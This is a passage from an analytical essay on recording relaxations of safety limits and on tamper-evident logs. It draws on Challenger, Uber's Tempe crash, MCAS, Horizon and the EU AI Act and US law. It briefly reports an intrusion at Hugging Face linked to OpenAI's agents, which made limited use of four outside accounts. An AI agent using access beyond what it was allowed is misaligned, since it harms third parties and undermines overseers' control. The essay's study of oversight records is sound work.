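- the simulator and the assumptions it makes about people and surroundings.

The satellite described earlier needed only 216 bytes per second because nothing around it reacts to its movements, while a car with eleven cameras needs far more. For a language model, an organisation would also have to save every outside service's replies, and the model may act differently each time it runs. Repeating OpenAI's evaluation many times with full safeguards could show how often intrusions occur, but it probably wouldn't give a definite answer about the July incident.

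For some relaxations, engineers can get evidence more easily by letting a protection calculate and log its commands without sending them to the machine, instead of turning it off completely. If Volvo's system had run this way, the NTSB would have had a record of how it responded to that road and that pedestrian, at least up to the moment when braking would have changed the scene. Volvo and Uber said that their radars were likely to interfere with each other, so the engineers would have had to solve that first.

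### Finding the same relaxation elsewhere

Investigators can find other affected systems quickly if the record identifies the exact version. The NTSB established that the Tempe vehicle and the rest of Uber's fleet of that Volvo model ran software version 2018.071.3pl, so they all had the same braking limits and one-second delay.

Searching by version number finds only copies of the same system. To find a similar weakness in a different part, investigators need to search by requirement. Marshall filed its constraint under the nozzle joint, but the requirement that a secondary O-ring should back up the primary applied to the field joints as well. A search for that requirement would have returned both joints. At the Challenger hearings, Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Presidential Commission, asked Mulloy why he hadn't put the same constraint on the field joint. He answered that he hadn't really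 thought about it, and suggested that damage to a secondary ring had seemed new and more serious.

Other affected systems can still cause accidents if they stay in use after they are found. After the crash in Indonesia, the FAA knew which aircraft had MCAS. In November 2018 it ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots, and the aircraft kept flying. The FAA estimated in December that the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. A second aircraft crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019.

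An organisation can then repair the system, the rule that allowed the relaxation, or both. Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history and to brake for unavoidable collisions, and it made Volvo's emergency braking available during automated driving. Those changes protected people near Uber's vehicles. The NTSB (2019) sent the federal road-safety regulator recommendations that would apply to every developer, including one to make voluntary safety self-assessments mandatory.

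Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose more about systems like MCAS to the FAA. After the Challenger accident, the Presidential Commission found that nothing had required all levels of management to consider launch constraints and their waivers. NASA gave people outside its programmes the power to waive technical requirements only after the loss of Columbia.

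### When tamper evidence would have mattered

Tamper evidence would not have changed the decision to launch Challenger. The waivers were genuine, and a secure log would have preserved the mistaken closure like any other entry. After the accident, the log could have confirmed when staff made that entry, which would have allowed a firmer judgement of Mulloy's explanation. A launch system that required Aldrich's signature on every waiver would have been more useful.

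Tamper evidence wouldn't have alerted the FAA engineers who didn't know about MCAS's new limits, because it can't protect a document that nobody submits. A record of the specification version would have been more useful. If the safety assessment had included a hash of the MCAS design it covered, the FAA could have compared it with a hash of the design in the finished aircraft and seen that the design had changed.

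The Indonesian investigation had a problem with the integrity of its records, but these concerned maintenance, not MCAS's limits. Investigators found that 31 pages were missing from the aircraft's maintenance log for October 2018. An engineer also supplied photographs as evidence that he had tested a replacement sensor, but they did not show the accident aircraft. Receipts and outside copies could have established what the missing pages contained. A receipt dated before the crash would not have made the photographs genuine, but it would have shown that nobody produced them afterwards.

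In Tempe, tamper evidence would have strengthened the account of the classifications and the one-second delay, which came from Uber's data alone. Volvo's modules confirmed only the SUV's speed and movements. Nothing suggests that Uber altered its data, which reflected badly on the company. Investigators would have more reason for doubt if the data favoured the company. A checkpoint sent from the vehicle before the crash wouldn't cover the final seconds, so the vehicle would have to send its last hash to an outside party immediately after the impact, before anyone from the company reached it.

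The Hugging Face incident provides the strongest case for tamper evidence, because OpenAI held most of the records that connected the intrusion to its models and was also the organisation under scrutiny. OpenAI worked with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its understanding of the incident. Advisers can check whether a conclusion follows from the logs they receive, but they can't rule out that the logs were changed unless earlier checkpoints were kept outside the organisation. To find omissions, they would also need a second record, such as Hugging Face's.

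The published accounts need similar protection. Dubach lists several revisions the organisations made after publication. OpenAI, for example, added that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services and that incidents involving two other organisations were separate. Dubach doesn't regard such changes as failures, because a dated correction preserves what an organisation knew and when it changed its mind. A silent edit would destroy that evidence unless somebody kept the first version.

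## What do laws require to be logged, and how do courts treat the logs?

The investigators of the Challenger, Tempe and Hugging Face cases worked mostly with records that organisations had kept for their own reasons. The EU's AI Act will require automatic logs, design documents and incident reports for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. But it has no rule requiring developers to log when they relax one of their own safety requirements, and its logging articles don't require tamper evidence. Even a log that satisfies the law may mislead a court, because a court can accept a record as genuine without knowing whether it is true or complete.

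### Which systems the AI Act covers, and from when

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The new dates depend on why a system counts as high-risk:

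- **2 December 2027** for uses that the Act lists in its Annex III, such as recruitment and parts of critical infrastructure.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as many medical devices.

Drones and self-driving cars are outside the logging rules because the Act leaves aviation and road vehicles to their own legislation. The Omnibus moved machinery, including industrial robots, into the same group. The European Commission must write matching rules for machinery that apply by August 2028.

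Suppose an insulin pump's controller has an approved requirement that predicted blood sugar must never fall below 70 mg/dL, but the engineers' toolbox made that limit soft by default. One night the controller relaxes the limit and delivers more insulin than the requirement allows.

Two provisions of the Omnibus could weaken the duties that apply even to this pump. First, the Commission has to specify by August 2027 where existing product laws protect people equally well, and it can then limit the Act's logging and documentation duties for those products. Second, if the manufacturer sells the first pump of a model before 2 August 2028, later units of that model stay exempt until the manufacturer significantly changes the design. If it loosened the glucose limit in 2029, it would have a reason to call the change insignificant.

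### Would the required records show a relaxation?

| Duty | Relaxed at design time | Relaxed at run time | Minimum retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Only if it may lead to a substantial modification or a risk | If the event is relevant to risk or monitoring | Six months |
| Technical documentation (Articles 11 and 18, Annex IV) | Probably, for major design choices and changes | Only in test logs | Ten years from market launch |
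| Serious-incident reports (Article 73) | Only if serious harm follows | Only if serious harm follows | None stated |

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after sale, and monitoring its operation. The article lists compulsory fields only for remote biometric identification systems.

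The pump's use of slack looks like an event relevant to risk, since low blood sugar can kill. But the Act takes its definition of risk from EU product law, under which a product presents a risk if the danger goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its purpose. A manufacturer that had approved small violations of the limit could argue that they were acceptable and so did not need to be logged.

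A non-binding logging guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), suggests what a conscientious manufacturer might record. Its sample log for an insulin system includes the time and size of each dose, blood sugar before and after, alerts, and changes to the prescription. An investigator could tell from those entries that the patient's blood sugar fell after a dose, but not that the controller had a limit and broke it. AESIA's general list of useful fields also includes the model's version and configuration parameters, which would help identify the specification version. Neither list has a field for which requirement was relaxed.

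Outside biometrics, Article 12 of the EU AI Act also doesn't require logs to name anyone, so a compliant log may not show who had authority. In interpreting the article, *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors are insufficient where people and AI systems work together, because failures often come from unclear roles, delegation or oversight.

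Design-time relaxations are more likely to appear in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires a description of what the system is designed to optimise for and "the relevance of the different parameters", which could cover a penalty weight. It also requires the reasons for key design choices, a description of relevant changes over the system's life, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Developers must explain only the trade-offs they made to comply with the Act's own requirements, such as accuracy and human oversight, so they may not have to explain a trade-off between the glucose limit and the patient's comfort.

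The European Commission's *Article 11* requires the manufacturer to have the documentation ready before the product goes on sale and to keep it up to date. However, a toolbox default that nobody noticed is unlikely to appear among the "key design choices" in that documentation. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends giving every training run a unique identifier so that engineers can reconstruct how they produced a model. A team could do the same for each build of the pump's controller, and could then at least recover the default from the stored settings.

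Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*, the manufacturer must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Providers and professional users need to keep the logs they control for only six months, unless the system's purpose or another law calls for longer. An investigator who arrived eight months after an incident might therefore find the document that permitted slack but no record of its use. If the pump was in a patient's home and held the only copy of its log, these articles might not require anyone to keep it, because the Act doesn't count private individuals as deployers.

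Article 73 requires an incident report only when there has been harm. A provider normally has 15 days to report after learning of a serious incident, or ten if someone has died. For medical devices, the article covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and injuries are reported under the separate medical device rules. A duty like this would not have required a report on any of the six shuttle flights that returned safely under a waived constraint. The Omnibus didn't postpone Article 73, but the rules that define high-risk systems don't apply yet, so the duty probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

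The EU's AI Office now supervises many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, though medical devices are among the exceptions. The European Parliament and Council gave the Office a new power to order a company to retain all the data and documents the Office needs to assess compliance, which could help after an incident. Such an order can stop a company from deleting its logs after six months, but it can't restore an entry that someone changed before the order arrived.

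### Does the Act require tamper evidence?

Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not require logs to be tamper-evident, but many companies that sell secure logging tell customers that it does. SupraWall, for example, writes that ordinary log files and database rows fail "Article 12's requirement for a tamper-evident chain of custody". Its checklist also tells developers to record each period of use, which the article requires only for remote biometric identification.

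Some of its competitors read the text more carefully. OriginStamp distinguishes the logging that the Act requires from integrity that a company can prove. Flux Point Studios' *EU AI Act Article 12. Plain English* (2026) promotes logs anchored to a public blockchain but concedes that the article doesn't specify a medium. However, the guide wrongly treats "over the lifetime of the system" as a retention period. The phrase describes how long the system must be able to record events. The logs themselves must be kept for at least six months.

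AgentLair (2026) accepts that Article 12 doesn't mention tamper evidence but argues that Articles 15 and 73 imply it. This is the best argument for the vendors' position, and the wording of both articles is against it:

- Article 15 requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. At most, that supports protecting a log from intruders. The manufacturer's own administrator is neither unauthorised nor a third party.
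- Article 73 forbids a provider to alter the AI system during an investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause, unless it informs the authorities first. The rule concerns the system, and it starts only after an incident.

AESIA lists integrity and authenticity among its principles of record management, but it defines them as freedom from *unauthorised* changes, so it leaves the same gap. Some US rules are more explicit. Securities rules require brokers to store electronic records either in a form that nobody can rewrite or with an audit trail of every modification and deletion. The Food and Drug Administration's rules for electronic records require time-stamped audit trails and forbid changes that obscure earlier entries.

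Companies may still be wise to buy tamper-evident logging. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out that a regulator may ask a company to prove that nobody altered its log, and ordinary application logs can't supply that proof. But buyers should know that they are adopting tamper evidence voluntarily, not to meet a legal requirement.

Standards could change the position in practice. In December 2025, AESIA listed two relevant drafts: prEN 18229-1, a European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, and prEN ISO/IEC 24970, an international one on AI system logging. Once the Commission has cited a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the Act on the points the standard covers. A clause on log integrity in such a standard would therefore strongly influence how companies protect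 their logs, although they could still choose another method. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council still cited late standards as a reason for postponing the rules.

### US state laws on frontier AI

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closer to covering a developer's own requirements. A large developer of frontier models must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance.

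The law provides for approved changes and for violations but has no procedure for waivers. Suppose a framework requires a certain test before every release, and a manager skips it once to meet a deadline. The developer has broken its framework, but SB 53 doesn't specifically require it to log the exception or name the manager. The developer must report critical safety incidents to the state, such as a loss of control that injures someone, but a skipped test isn't one. The easiest lawful course may be to write the framework loosely enough to permit exceptions, so that there is no departure to record.

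New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and incident reports. Illinois SB 315 adds audits from 2028. An auditor could find a skipped test by comparing the framework with the release records, but only if the developer recorded which tests it ran. A log of exceptions would make the audit much quicker and give the auditor a list of the developer's violations.

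### What it takes to get a log into a US court

A party offering a record in US federal court must first authenticate it, which means showing that the record is what the party claims it is. Since December 2017, two provisions of the Federal Rules of Evidence have let a qualified person do this with a written certificate, usually without testifying.

Rule 902(13) covers machine-generated records. After the pump's user is injured, an engineer could certify that the log came from the pump's software and that the logging process produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers copies. A forensic examiner could certify that the hash of the copy in court matches the hash of the file on the pump.

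Neither certificate would reveal a faulty glucose sensor. The engineer's certificate includes a claim that the process is accurate, but according to the official notes on the rules, a certificate establishes only authenticity, and the opposing side can still object that the information is unreliable. A matching hash also doesn't rule out edits made before hashing.

The hearsay rule also applies to statements that people write into a log. It generally excludes a safety lead's written reason for permitting slack if the company offers it to prove that the reason was true. An exception admits business records that someone with knowledge made at about the time of the event, as a regular practice, unless the opponent shows that they are untrustworthy. The rule normally doesn't exclude the company's own entry if the injured patient offers it against the company.

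A related exception, Rule 803(7), matters more for silent relaxations. A party can use the absence of an entry to show that something didn't happen, provided the organisation regularly recorded events of that kind. The pump's manufacturer might argue that the limit held because its log has no entry for relaxing it. If the toolbox softened the limit without sending the change to the logger, that argument would be wrong, and the patient would have to show that the log was never able to record such an event.

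### The Post Office Horizon cases

In Britain, the courts' trust in computer records led to hundreds of wrongful convictions. From about 2000, the Post Office required the sub-postmasters who ran its local branches to use Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from them and often prosecuted. Courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters between 1999 and 2015, many based on Horizon's figures.

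Fujitsu's engineers kept a Known Error Log of faults in Horizon, the Post Office's branch accounting software. They could also enter or change data in branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing, and some of these entries could look as if the sub-postmaster had made them. For years the Post Office denied that such access was possible, and it resisted disclosing the error log. In December 2019, the judge in *Bates v Post Office*, the civil case that exposed the remote access, found that it had existed and that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls.

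In 2010, for example, Seema Misra was tried for stealing about £74,000 from her branch in Surrey, which she denied. Her lawyers asked repeatedly for more information about Horizon's faults. The Post Office relied on a Fujitsu engineer, who defended the system's reliability. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability and to disclose what it knew. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

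Fujitsu's standard witness statements already assured courts that integrity checks protected the stored audit data. Those checks could show that the data hadn't changed in storage, but the dispute was about how the data had got there, so better hashing wouldn't have saved the defendant. The defence needed the error log and the records of remote access, and both belonged to the other side.

English law made those records harder to obtain. Until 2000, a statute required prosecutors to show that a computer had been working properly before they could use its output. Parliament repealed it after the Law Commission found it impractical, and courts fell back on an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. A defendant had to produce that evidence first, but whoever ran the machine usually held it.

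The 2024 statute dealt with the convictions and left the presumption in place. The Ministry of Justice held a call for evidence on reform from January to April 2025, and suggested excluding routine material such as text messages and photographs from any reform because a trial could hardly examine the software behind each one. A group of lawyers and computer scientists, including the barrister Paul Marshall, had earlier proposed a middle course, in which anyone relying on a computer record would first have to disclose the system's known errors, its change records and how its operator controls access. For a system like the insulin pump, relaxation records would belong in that disclosure, because they identify times when the software didn't enforce its approved limits.

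### Is it safer not to keep a log?

In August 2013 a lawyer advising the Post Office wrote that he had learned of an instruction to shred minutes of a call about Horizon's problems. The Post Office held these calls because he had recommended collecting reports of the problems in one place. Somebody apparently saw the resulting record as a danger.

That fear is rational. A signed log entry permitting slack shows that the manufacturer knew its pump might break the glucose limit and accepted that risk. A patient's lawyer could use the entry to prove this knowledge, which may increase the damages. Without the entry, the lawyer would have to reconstruct the relaxation from solver settings. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods found the same behaviour in cybersecurity in interviews with more than 60 people in the field. Lawyers who managed the response to a breach often told investigators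 not to write down recommendations, or to produce no report at all, because they feared the documents would end up in court.

Courts can also hold a missing log against the party responsible for it. Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can act if a party loses electronic information that it should have preserved for litigation. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the information, the court can tell the jury to presume that the contents were unfavourable, or decide the case against that party. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, requires courts to presume a defect when a defendant disobeys an order to disclose relevant evidence.

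Both rules apply mainly to records that exist or once existed. A company that deletes its relaxation log after an accident is in serious legal trouble, but one that never had a log has nothing to preserve or disclose. A cautious lawyer would therefore see keeping no log as less risky than keeping one with gaps, even though a log with gaps is better for safety.

One answer is protected reporting. US pilots can report their own mistakes to a system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. NASA removes the names, and the regulator generally can't use the reports to punish anyone, except when they concern accidents or crimes. Such reporting only covers mistakes that people notice, so it would help more with waivers than with defaults that nobody knows about. Legal protection can also keep evidence from victims, though the Post Office hid evidence without it. A 2005 US law on patient safety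 sensibly protects the analysis that hospitals send to outside safety organisations, but not the patient's original medical record. Under a similar rule, the pump's manufacturer could discuss its relaxation records candidly with an outside body, and the records would stay available to a court.

The other answer is to make the log compulsory, so that no company gains by doing without one. California's autonomous vehicle law requires a separate device that stores sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision in a read-only format, and the data must be preserved for three years. Thirty seconds is several times the length of the whole sequence in Tempe. The rule works because it specifies what to record and in what form. Article 12 leaves both largely to the provider, so a manufacturer that fears its own log can record little and still argue that it complied. A rule that required an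 entry for every approved limit, relaxed or not, would prevent this.
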